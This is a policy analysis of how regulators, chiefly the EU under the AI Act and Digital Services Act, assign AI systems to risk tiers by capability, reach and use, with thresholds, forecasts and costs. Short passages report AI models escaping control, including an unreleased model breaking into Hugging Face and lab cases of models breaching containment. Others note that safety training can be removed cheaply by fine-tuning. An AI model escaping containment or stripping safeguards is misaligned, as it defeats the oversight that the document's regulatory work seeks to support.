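Outsiders could not count a model's users themselves. Downloads, search traffic and news coverage measure its popularity, but they don't show how many Europeans used it last month or when its use fell below a threshold. Surveys don't work either, because most chatbot users don't know which version of which model is answering them.

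Whether the EU can require such reports is less clear, and Röttger and colleagues leave that legal question aside. They do ask whether the duties for the top tier would do much about harms that come from a model's wide reach. In the third draft of the EU's Code of Practice for these models, the four main risks all came from frontier capabilities. A provider could still test for bias as part of its general risk assessment, but securing a model against theft does not reduce a political slant that every user already encounters.

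### User counts in EU law

| Rule | Who counts | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU to whom the model is available | 10,000 | The Commission presumes that the model has a high impact on the EU market |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered end-users | None | The Commission takes the number into account |
| Digital Services Act | Monthly users of an online platform or search engine in the EU | 45 million | Risk assessments, outside audits, access to data for researchers and regulators |
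| Joint Research Centre study | People who send a model more than N requests a month | Millions (suggested) | Reach becomes one reason to treat the model as a systemic risk |

Annex XIII of the AI Act lists what the Commission must consider when it decides whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, including whether the model has been made available to at least 10,000 business users. Because this threshold measures availability, a business that signed up for a cloud service offering the model counts even if it never sent the model a request. The threshold also counts a dentist's practice the same as a phone company that puts the model on 20 million handsets.

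It is unclear whether reach alone can put a model in the top tier. The Act's preamble describes a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities, which a popular model may lack. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to take reach into account, and propose reach as one of several criteria.

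The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a firmer rule. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot in this tier (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's search function. The law predates ChatGPT, and *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) examines how its categories apply to such a service. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*) had argued in 2023 that a chatbot with web access fits the law's definition of a search engine, a service that can in principle search all websites.

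Counting only the people who use a chatbot's search function lowers its user count. OpenAI declared 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. Someone who uses ChatGPT only to write letters is not counted. This made no difference for ChatGPT, since the declared figure is more than three times the threshold. But a chatbot with 60 million users, of whom 40 million search the web, would stay out of the tier if the Commission counted its users the same way.

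### Where the counts go wrong

Companies calculate and declare these figures themselves. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the game platform Roblox declared 46.6 million EU users and the discussion site Reddit declared 57.2 million. If more than 3.4% of Roblox's declared users were second accounts of the same people, its true figure would be below the 45 million threshold. ChatGPT's true figure would be below the threshold only if duplicates made up 72% of its total. Regulators can therefore accept rough counts from most companies and audit only those near the threshold.

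Users who come through other companies' products are harder to count. Suppose a developer's own chatbot has 3 million users in Europe, and 2,000 businesses use the same model through an API. One of those businesses runs a homework app with 4 million users. The developer counts 3,002,000 users, because it sees the app as a single customer. If the company behind the app also reports its users, the total is 7,002,000. The model therefore passes a threshold of 5 million only if that company reports.

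The larger total is too high, though, if some people use both products. If a million pupils use both, the model has only about 6 million users, and the total overstates its reach by about 17%. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect overall, but the effect may be larger for a popular model that people use through a chatbot at home, an office program at work and an assistant on their phones. Surveys could help measure this overlap. They can't identify model versions, but people generally know which AI products they use.

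User counts miss some of the people who use downloadable models. A company that hosts such a model for others would report its users, but a person who runs a copy on a laptop would not. Röttger and colleagues reasonably assume that these private copies add little to a count measured against a threshold in the millions. Download figures can't supply the missing numbers, because one download may serve an app with a million users and one laboratory may download the same file hundreds of times for automated tests.

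The number of users per model also depends on what counts as a separate model. The study treats each exact version as one, such as the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A company with 60 million users spread evenly over 12 versions would therefore report 5 million for each, although the versions may share the same biases. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by using the number of users of a service, whatever model the service runs.

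User counts also arrive late. Stanciuc reports that ChatGPT's figure was an average over the six months to March 2026, and the designation followed five months later. For a service that grows by 10% a month, a six-month average of 45 million means about 56 million users in the final month and 91 million by the time of designation. However, a regulator doesn't always have to wait, because reach is fairly predictable before release if a developer plans to put a new model into a product that already has 150 million users. The delay matters most for a new product that suddenly becomes popular.

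### Models used only inside their developer

A model used only inside its developer's company has almost no reach. The Joint Research Centre method covers private interfaces for employees, so in principle it would include such a model, but a developer with 5,000 employees would report at most 5,000 users. The unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had no customers. It was dangerous because of what it could do and which networks it could get into, neither of which depends on the number of users.

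Internal models can affect the public in other ways. If one speeds up AI research, more capable models arrive sooner, and outsiders have less time to prepare. If it writes most of a company's code, a flaw in its behaviour can end up in products that millions of people use. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the developer's safeguards.

The number of users also doesn't measure how much work such a model does, because one researcher can run many agents at once. If each of those 5,000 employees ran 200 agents, the company would report 5,000 users while running a million agents. A regulator would learn more by asking how many agents run at the same time, which systems they can change, and what share of their actions a person checks. Having few users makes a model less likely to spread the same bias across the population, but it is not evidence that a capable model is safe.

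### How the AI Act lists sensitive uses

Röttger and colleagues assume that a regulator knows nothing about the content of people's requests, so their method counts a request for a film recommendation the same as a request to rank job applicants. They deliberately leave out how critical the setting is, which the AI Act covers in the part that sorts systems by use.

An AI system can be high-risk under either of two routes. The first covers products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second route covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas.

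| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety of road traffic and of water, gas, heating and electricity supplies |
| Education | Deciding on admissions; assessing learning; detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruitment; promotion and dismissal; monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Public benefits; credit scores; life and health insurance; emergency calls |
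| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence; estimating the risk of reoffending |
| Migration | Examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democracy | Assisting judges; influencing elections |

Only the listed uses are high-risk under Annex III, and many uses in these areas are not listed. For example, a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not high-risk under Annex III, but one that also compares the face with a criminal database is. Both examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which explain how the Commission reads the list.

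The guidelines were due in February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. It accepted comments until 23 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, and the guidelines were still a draft in early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament.

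Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. A regulator can therefore place a system in a tier before anyone has used it, which would be impossible with a user count. The number of users doesn't affect the tier, so a recruitment tool with one customer is in the same tier as one with 10,000. A provider also can't avoid the tier by having a person approve each output, because that doesn't change what the system is for.

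However, providers describe the purpose themselves and have a reason to describe it narrowly. The European Commission tries to limit this. A line in the terms of service that rules out recruitment will not help a provider whose advertisements show the product sorting CVs. Splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules will not help either, because the Commission would assess modules that jointly influence a decision as one system. It would treat a group of cooperating AI agents the same way.

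### The exemption for systems with little influence

A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk tier if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. Under Article 6(3), it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a written decision;
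- it looks for patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marks, without replacing them unless a person properly reviews the case;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files.

No system qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. For example, software that checks an employer's past hiring decisions for bias can be exempt if it works with anonymous records, but not if it also evaluates individual recruiters.

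Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. Under the European Commission's draft, they have to enter the system in an EU database and document their reasons before they sell it. National authorities can overrule them and fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the duties.

In the first borderline case, a recruiter gives an AI system a list of tasks and required qualifications, and the system turns them into a job description. The European Commission treats this as a narrow procedural task and exempts it. If the system gets only a rough description of the position and chooses the qualifications itself, it is high-risk, because the qualifications affect who can get the job and a system that derives them from past hiring may repeat past discrimination. Both versions could use the same language model and the same text box. If a recruiter types only "marketing manager"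 into the exempt tool and it fills in the qualifications, it has in effect become the high-risk version.

A tool that ranks vacancies can be classified differently depending on who uses it. If a jobseeker enters their skills and experience and gets a ranking of vacancies that nobody else sees, the tool is not on the list of high-risk uses. The European Commission reasons that the jobseeker controls the tool and that it is separate from the employer's selection process. If an employment agency uses a system that matches candidates with vacancies and suggests postings to jobseekers, the system is high-risk because the agency's staff may rely heavily on it.

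If a job-search tool ranks engineering jobs lower for women, a woman who uses it may never learn of a vacancy that would have suited her, and she has no way to notice what she missed. The Commission treats targeted job advertisements as high-risk for much the same reason, since targeting determines who finds out about a vacancy. A popular tool for jobseekers could also affect many more people than one employment agency's software.

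A regulator could measure material influence by giving recruiters similar applications and randomly attaching a high or low score from the tool to each. If recruiters invited 40% of the applicants with high scores and 15% of those with low scores, the difference in scores would be changing the invitation rate by 25 percentage points. With 500 applications in each group, the margin of error would be about 5 points. Classification under the AI Act doesn't require such an experiment, because it depends on the provider's intended use of the system.

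### China's test of public influence

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover only generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise society. The measures thus combine reach and sensitivity, but they have no threshold number of users and no list of uses like Annex III. A public chatbot can face these duties even if nobody uses it for hiring or lending, while an employer's internal screening tool falls outside the measures. The scheme is closer to Röttger and colleagues' concern about public opinion than to the EU's concern about individual decisions. Like any scheme based on public access, it leaves out a developer's internal models.

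### When one assistant has thousands of purposes

A list of uses works best for products with one purpose. A general assistant may write a birthday poem, explain a rent contract and compare two job applicants. The European Commission would treat such an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the listed uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Taken literally, this would put many general chatbots in the high-risk tier unless their providers clearly exclude those uses in all their material.

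An employer who ignores the exclusion may take on the duties of a provider, because under Article 25 these duties can pass to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. That makes sense for a software firm that turns an assistant into a recruitment product, but a shop owner who pastes 30 CVs into a chatbot has no way to document how the model works or what data went into it.

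Some sensitive uses are not on the list. It includes emotion recognition only when the system relies on biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The European Commission does not consider the content of typed text to be biometric data. A companion chatbot that detects despair in a teenager's messages and responds badly could do serious harm, but this part of the list would not cover it. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses, though it will usually be reacting to uses that are already common.

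A regulator could instead find out what people use an assistant for. The provider could draw a random sample of conversations and have a language model sort them by purpose, so that staff would not have to read them. If one conversation in a thousand were about screening job applicants, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them, enough to estimate the share to within about 20% of its value. For an assistant with 100 million conversations a day, that share would mean 100,000 such conversations daily. The assistant could still stay outside the high-risk tier if its provider had consistently excluded recruitment as a use, even though a specialised tool that handled a fifth as many would fall within it.

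## Assigning a system to a tier and reassigning it when it changes

After rating a system's capability, reach and use sensitivity, a regulator needs a rule for combining the three ratings into one tier. Some rules place a system in the top tier if any rating is high, while others exclude it from that tier if any rating is low. Someone also has to review the tier when the system gains users or tools or is trained further.

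### Combining the ratings

Suppose a regulator rates all three from 0 to 3 and numbers the tiers the same way. Three simple rules give very different results for the same four systems.

| System | Capability | Reach | Sensitivity | Highest rating | Lowest rating | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model used only by its developer | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Modest chatbot with 200 million users | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.67 |
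| Modest model that screens job applicants at one firm | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Downloadable model, use unknown | 2 | ? | ? | 2 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0.67 to 2.67 |

A regulator that lets the highest rating decide the tier assumes that a high rating on any one of the three is enough for serious harm. That assumption fits these examples well. The developer's internal model could break into a network even with no customers, the chatbot could influence millions of people in the same direction, and the screening model could leave someone without a livelihood.

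The rule doesn't account for risks adding up, so a system rated 2 on all three scales gets a lower tier than one rated 3, 0 and 0, even though the first may well do more damage. The rule also makes false alarms more likely. If a system is just below the top level on all three scales, and each rating has an independent 5% chance of being too high, the system has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95^3) of landing in the top tier by mistake.

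Setting the tier by the lowest rating assumes that harm requires all three factors. Some harms do. To swing an election, a chatbot would probably have to be persuasive, popular and in use for political questions. Applied to every system, though, this rule would put the internal model and the screening model in the bottom tier and the chatbot only one tier higher.

An average assumes that a low rating makes up for a high one, as if the internal model's lack of customers made it worse at hacking. Weights don't solve the problem. If capability, reach and sensitivity have weights c, r and s that add up to one, the three systems score

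internal model: 3c + s
chatbot: c + 3r + s = 1 + 2r
screening model: c + 3s

The scores of the internal model and the screening model add up to 4(1 − r), so at least one of them is no more than 2(1 − r). A larger r raises the chatbot's score but lowers the total for the other two. The best compromise is r = 1/4 with c and s equal, which gives all three systems a score of 1.5, so no set of weights can bring all three above the middle of the scale.

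The regulator could also write out a table with a tier for every combination of ratings. The table would have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, and the only restriction is that a higher rating must never lead to a lower tier. A table can put a system rated 2, 2 and 2 in the top tier, which none of the simple rules would do. But someone has to justify 64 decisions, and a company whose product is in a borderline cell will dispute the tier.

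The rules handle missing information differently, as the downloadable model shows. If the highest rating sets the tier, the regulator knows that the model belongs at least in tier 2 and can act on that. If the lowest rating sets it, the regulator knows only that the model belongs no higher than tier 2. If the average sets it, the tier could be almost anything.

### Two published proposals

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, let the highest rating decide. They use four axes (capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in the system's domain, and a combination of declared use and demonstrated safety), and the tier is

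T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

where each T is 1, 2 or 3. Their tiers determine who may use a system. Anyone may use a tier 1 system anonymously, while tier 3 systems are only for vetted organisations that accept logging and identity checks. The autonomy axis runs from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources or start further agents, and the top two of its five levels push a system towards tier 3 even if its test scores don't. Reach has no axis of its own. It enters only because "mass communication at scale" is one of the high-consequence domains, so it is unclear where the popular chatbot would go.

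Two of the proposal's rules would improve any scheme. First, a developer's declared purpose can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so calling a frontier model an educational tool doesn't put it in a lower tier. Second, if a developer hasn't yet shown that a system's safeguards work, the system may go one tier higher until it does. By that logic, the downloadable model would start in tier 3. Toh and Jain consider such models especially hard to assess because other people can remove the safeguards after testing. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200.

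Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, instead requires a system to meet several conditions at once. A system enters the lowest of three tiers if it scores above 60% on a broad battery of abilities and above 0.75 on an index of stability. The thresholds for the highest tier are 90% and 0.9. The index is the geometric mean of three quantities between 0 and 1: how well the system's pattern of strengths holds when test conditions change, how much of what it has learned it still retains days later, and how reliably it corrects its own errors. Reynolds wants to exclude systems that do well on the day of the test only because of a long context window or an attached database.

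This makes sense for deciding whether a system is generally intelligent, which is what the proposal is about. It would be a poor way to find dangerous systems. A model that scores 95% on the battery and 0.9 for both consistency and self-correction, but forgets almost everything between sessions (0.05), has a stability index of

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 0.34

and doesn't enter even the lowest tier. A burglar with a bad memory can still open the safe. Reynolds also argues that several conditions are harder to game than one, which is true for a developer who wants a high score. A developer who wants to avoid the duties of a tier has an easier time, because failing one condition is enough.

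Neither proposal has been tested empirically. Reynolds describes the thresholds as templates that regulators should replace once they have data from many models, and Toh and Jain don't apply their criteria to any real system. The choice between the rules therefore rests on argument, and the stronger case is for using the highest rating as the default, provided the duties depend on which rating was high. The internal model needs protection against theft and escape, the chatbot needs checks for bias, and the screening model needs human oversight and a way for applicants to complain.

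### Entering the top tier in the EU

The AI Act comes close to this, since either high-impact capabilities or a designation is enough to put a model in the top tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how this works in practice. They don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The provider must estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission and must give the figure to two significant digits, along with the method behind it. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep counting compute for as long as the model exists. Suppose pretraining takes 8 × 10^24 operations and the provider adds 3 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning months after release, bringing the total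 to 1.1 × 10^25. The provider must then notify the Commission, even though the model is already on the market.

With the notification, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced. It can submit test results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the training methods. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which becomes harder the further the model is above the compute threshold.

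A provider can't move a model out of the tier by promising filters or monitoring, because the Commission regards the underlying risk as still present and treats safeguards as part of the provider's duties. Otherwise, having safeguards would exempt a provider from the requirement to have them.

Filing a rebuttal doesn't suspend the duties, which apply from the moment the model meets the condition until the Commission accepts the arguments. Providers therefore gain nothing by submitting weak arguments to delay, but a provider with a good case must also meet the top tier's duties while it waits. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and hear the provider. If it accepts them, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still put the model back in the tier.

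The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to designate models that the compute threshold misses. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The provider's duties then start when it learns of the decision. If a provider should have notified the Commission and didn't, its duties count from the moment the model met the condition, and it may have to pay a fine.

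A designated provider can ask for a reassessment six months after its designation at the earliest. After each refusal, it must wait another six months before asking again. Each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. A general rise in what the best models can do would presumably qualify as a new reason, since the European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to change over time.

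The panel that can issue alerts is new; the Commission appointed its members in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In late November the members were still scoping their first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. They have already contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information on every case in which a model breached containment and on whether the EU was affected.

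Those cases expose a gap in the procedure. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission narrows this exception by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. An internal model that writes code for a commercial product may therefore be covered, while one that only runs experiments may not be. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the investigation of the two companies raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes during testing.

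The Act treats the four systems very differently. The screening model is high-risk because of its use. The chatbot is subject to transparency duties, and it is legally uncertain whether the Commission could designate its model for its popularity alone. The downloadable model is in the top tier if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, whatever its licence. The frontier model that never leaves its developer is the most capable of the four, but it might not be in any tier.

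### When a modified model counts as new

If a provider keeps training its own model, the European Commission regards the result as the same model. The model's life begins with the main pretraining run and includes everything the provider later does to it. A provider therefore can't leave the tier by renaming an update. It doesn't have to start over with every version, but it must update the documentation and keep assessing the risks.

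A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it took more than a third of the original training compute, which is 10^25 operations for a model trained with 3 × 10^25. If the original model poses systemic risk, the new one is presumed to pose it too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

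Many companies won't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. If the model actually took 10^26 operations, this is a tenth of the usual limit, so the original developer's secrecy makes the rule stricter for companies that build on the model.

The bigger problem is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning it on another 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18, about 67,000 times less than the one-third limit. Yet Toh and Jain cite work in which roughly a hundred examples were enough to undo a model's safety training. The European Commission calls its criterion indicative and admits that few modifications currently meet it.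 The Commission could still decide that a small modification changed the risk significantly, but a company that checks only the compute threshold would have no reason to report one.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes using changes in behaviour to decide whether a modified model counts as new. Evaluators could compare the original and modified versions' results for each ability, or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that the ability results miss. Suppose both versions answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the new one fails 150 that the old one solved and solves 150 that the old one failed. Their totals are identical, but their results differ on 30% of the questions.

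Such tests take time and money, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider cheaper proxies, such as the amount of data or computation used in the modification. Researchers would first have to show that a proxy predicts changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no method that would let a provider calculate in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model, and they doubt that one will appear soon. They leave open how much change makes a model new, since they see this as a question of law and policy.

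A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the legal requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A system that keeps learning from its users can avoid repeated assessments if the provider described the expected changes beforehand. Providers of large neural networks will find this hard to do honestly, for the reason Pacchiardi and colleagues give.

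A system can also change tier without any technical change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a system repurposed for a high-risk area. It adds that general-purpose models and agents are particularly hard to classify.

| Change | Rating that may rise | Consequence under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The provider trains the model further | Capability | Same model; the extra compute adds to the total |
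| Another company trains it with more than a third of the original compute | Capability | That company becomes the provider of a new model |
| The provider adds tools or lets the model work for longer | Capability | No change in training compute; only continuous risk assessment would catch it |
| The number of users grows | Reach | The Commission can consider it when deciding on designation |
| A customer starts using the system to rank job applicants | Sensitivity | The customer may take on the duties of a high-risk provider |

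### Keeping tiers up to date

A tier can go out of date even if the system stays the same. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator review the tests, thresholds and testing instructions every six months. Each review would set the threshold between the weakest model that still counts as one of the most advanced and the strongest model that doesn't. They expect the threshold only to rise. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a threshold would be up to seven points behind the frontier by the next review.

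The legal process is slower. The European Commission can change the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If they took the full six months, the next six-monthly review would be due before the results of the last one took effect.

Forecasts can give companies time to prepare for the next tier. Providers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Those that do must define their own tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. Suppose a company's best model scores 166 and its next tier starts at 170. If scores rise by 14 points a year, the company has about three and a half months. If the pace could be anywhere between 10 and 20 points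 a year, it has roughly two and a half to five months. A company that needs six months to improve its security should therefore have started already.

A forecast is useful only if someone is responsible for acting on it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

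Between reviews, specific events should prompt a retest. The European Commission expects providers to assess risks continuously, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions, but leaves them to work out what that means for a particular model. A sensible rule would depend on how far the model is below the next threshold. If better tools typically raise a score by at most five points, a model 12 points below the threshold can wait for the next scheduled test, while one three points below should be tested with the new tools before its customers get them. Developers should fully test a model before releasing it for download, whatever its score, because they can't take back the copies.

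### Who runs the tests

Toh and Jain compare three candidates for assigning tiers. Developers assign tiers quickly, but nobody verifies their results. Regulators have authority but are slow and tend to use crude thresholds. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, that certifies tiers against published criteria.

The EU combines all three. Providers test their own models, external evaluators add their findings, and the AI Office can run its own evaluations, though its capacity to do so is small. The unit responsible had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. If a comparable assessment needed four people for that long, it would take 44 working weeks, about one person's year. All 36 staff could then complete 36 assessments a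 year if they did nothing else, and perhaps a dozen if they also handled notifications, rebuttals and incidents. That might be enough to assess each leading developer's best models thoroughly once, but not to retest them after every important change.

The AI Office will therefore depend on external evaluators and has to know which ones to trust. It is developing a system for scoring their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the field they are testing, such as biology or cybersecurity, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence. Financial independence will be hard to achieve while developers pay for many of the evaluations.

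Good evaluators also need enough access. Someone who can only send prompts to a finished product can run capability tests, but can't see the internal models, the incident records or how much of the company's work the models do. The AI Office is now considering embedded evaluation, in which outside experts get access similar to employees' for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions cover how long the access should last, whether evaluators should hear about new training methods in advance, who settles disputes over the scope of an assessment, and on what grounds a provider may delay or redact a report. It also raises the possibility of cooling-off periods and rotating evaluators, since people who work inside a company for months may come to see things its way.

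## What a threshold costs and who bears it

A threshold costs roughly the number of systems above it times the compliance cost per system, plus whatever developers give up to stay below it. Regulators also pay, because they need staff to read the notifications and check the tests.

### How many models the lines catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will cross the compute thresholds. They projected total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes in proportions based on earlier years. Epoch AI's similar forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), includes only notable models, such as those that set a record or have many users.

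| Forecast | Line | Date | Models above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 (10 to 80 in other scenarios) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 235 (61 to 528) |
| Kumar and Manning | One tenth of the largest run so far | Each year from 2025 to 2028 | 14 to 16 new models |

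The first four rows are running totals. Epoch AI's median forecast doubles about once a year, which would give about 120 models above 10^26 at the start of 2029, well inside Kumar and Manning's range. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would catch about the same number of models each year, because it rises as that run grows. This matters to a small regulator such as the EU's AI Office, which could perhaps assess a dozen models thoroughly each year, close to the 14 to 16 that a relative threshold would catch.

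The data for 2026 suggest that the forecasts for 10^26 are too high. Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run would grow 4.6-fold a year. It estimated that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. According to Our World in Data, the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database in December 2026 was 9.4 × 10^26, for GPT-6 Astra, released 19 months after Grok-3. At the assumed pace, the record would have grown elevenfold in that time, but it only doubled. Grok-3 was unusually large for its time, so this comparison overstates the slowdown. But Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations also suggests that the forecasts are too high.

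Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models exceed a given compute threshold. Our World in Data notes that about half of the 1,102 notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the best public list is Epoch AI's from mid-2025, which has 33 models above the threshold and 22 more that might be. Epoch AI considers only nine of the 33 estimates precise. Its estimates inferred from test scores were typically off by a factor of 2.2, and a dozen of the 33 models exceed the threshold by no more than that factor.

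The 33 models come from 12 developers. Most of the developers are very large companies such as Google and Meta, but the list also includes Mistral and Inflection, which were start-ups when they trained their models. Epoch AI doesn't separately count variants built on the same training run, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 would count as one model. A law that counted each variant separately would cover many more models.

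A relative line at one tenth of the largest run would now be at 9.4 × 10^25, almost exactly the 10^26 that California and New York use, but the match is temporary. If the largest run grew 4.3-fold a year, as training runs for notable models have since 2010, the relative line would be at 4 × 10^26 by late 2027. The state laws would then cover every model between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, and the relative line would cover none of them.

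### Why a capability line catches ever cheaper models

A threshold based on a fixed test score catches more models each year as developers find cheaper ways to reach that score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, getting 75% on GPQA-diamond cost 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

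The cost of reaching a given score fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles. It falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. A regulator who sets a threshold at the frontier should therefore expect most of the price drop in the first year or so, perhaps before the law takes effect.

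Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses more than 21,000 posted prices and finds a much slower fall. After adjusting for model quality, Zhu estimates that prices fell by about half each year (0.73 log points). The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens. Zhu's estimate also depends on which tests are used to measure quality. Leaving out tests that show signs of contamination hardly changes the ranking of the models but changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points.

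Zhu's index tracks market prices, while Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of reaching a given score. The lowest cost matters more for a threshold, because the threshold applies to any model that reaches the score, including one that few people buy. But it would be a mistake to infer that dangerous work has become 13 times cheaper in a year. A cyberattack is a long task, and Zhu's figures for completed tasks give reason to doubt that its cost has fallen that much.

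Both estimates are about running a model, but the cost of training one also matters because developers pay for the duties. Suppose a model exactly at a capability line takes $100 million of computing to train, and its developer spends $2 million on compliance. If training becomes six times as efficient each year, a new model at the same line costs $17 million to train after one year and $2.8 million after two, even if chip prices don't fall. If compliance still costs $2 million, it has gone from 2% of the training cost to 72%.

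Models above the threshold also become easier to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. If the threshold stayed fixed at today's frontier, its duties would soon apply to models that people can run at home, including some from small companies or university groups.

The regulator has good reason to raise the threshold only if the capability has become harmless. If the model can help someone make a weapon, its low price makes it more dangerous because more people can afford it.

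### What compliance costs a firm

The best-known estimates of the AI Act's compliance costs date from 2021, before lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission hired a team led by the Brussels think tank CEPS to estimate the cost of complying with its proposal. The team listed the tasks that each requirement would create, estimated the hours, and multiplied them by typical wages. For a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop, it estimated that meeting the five main requirements would cost about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. A company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to run it.

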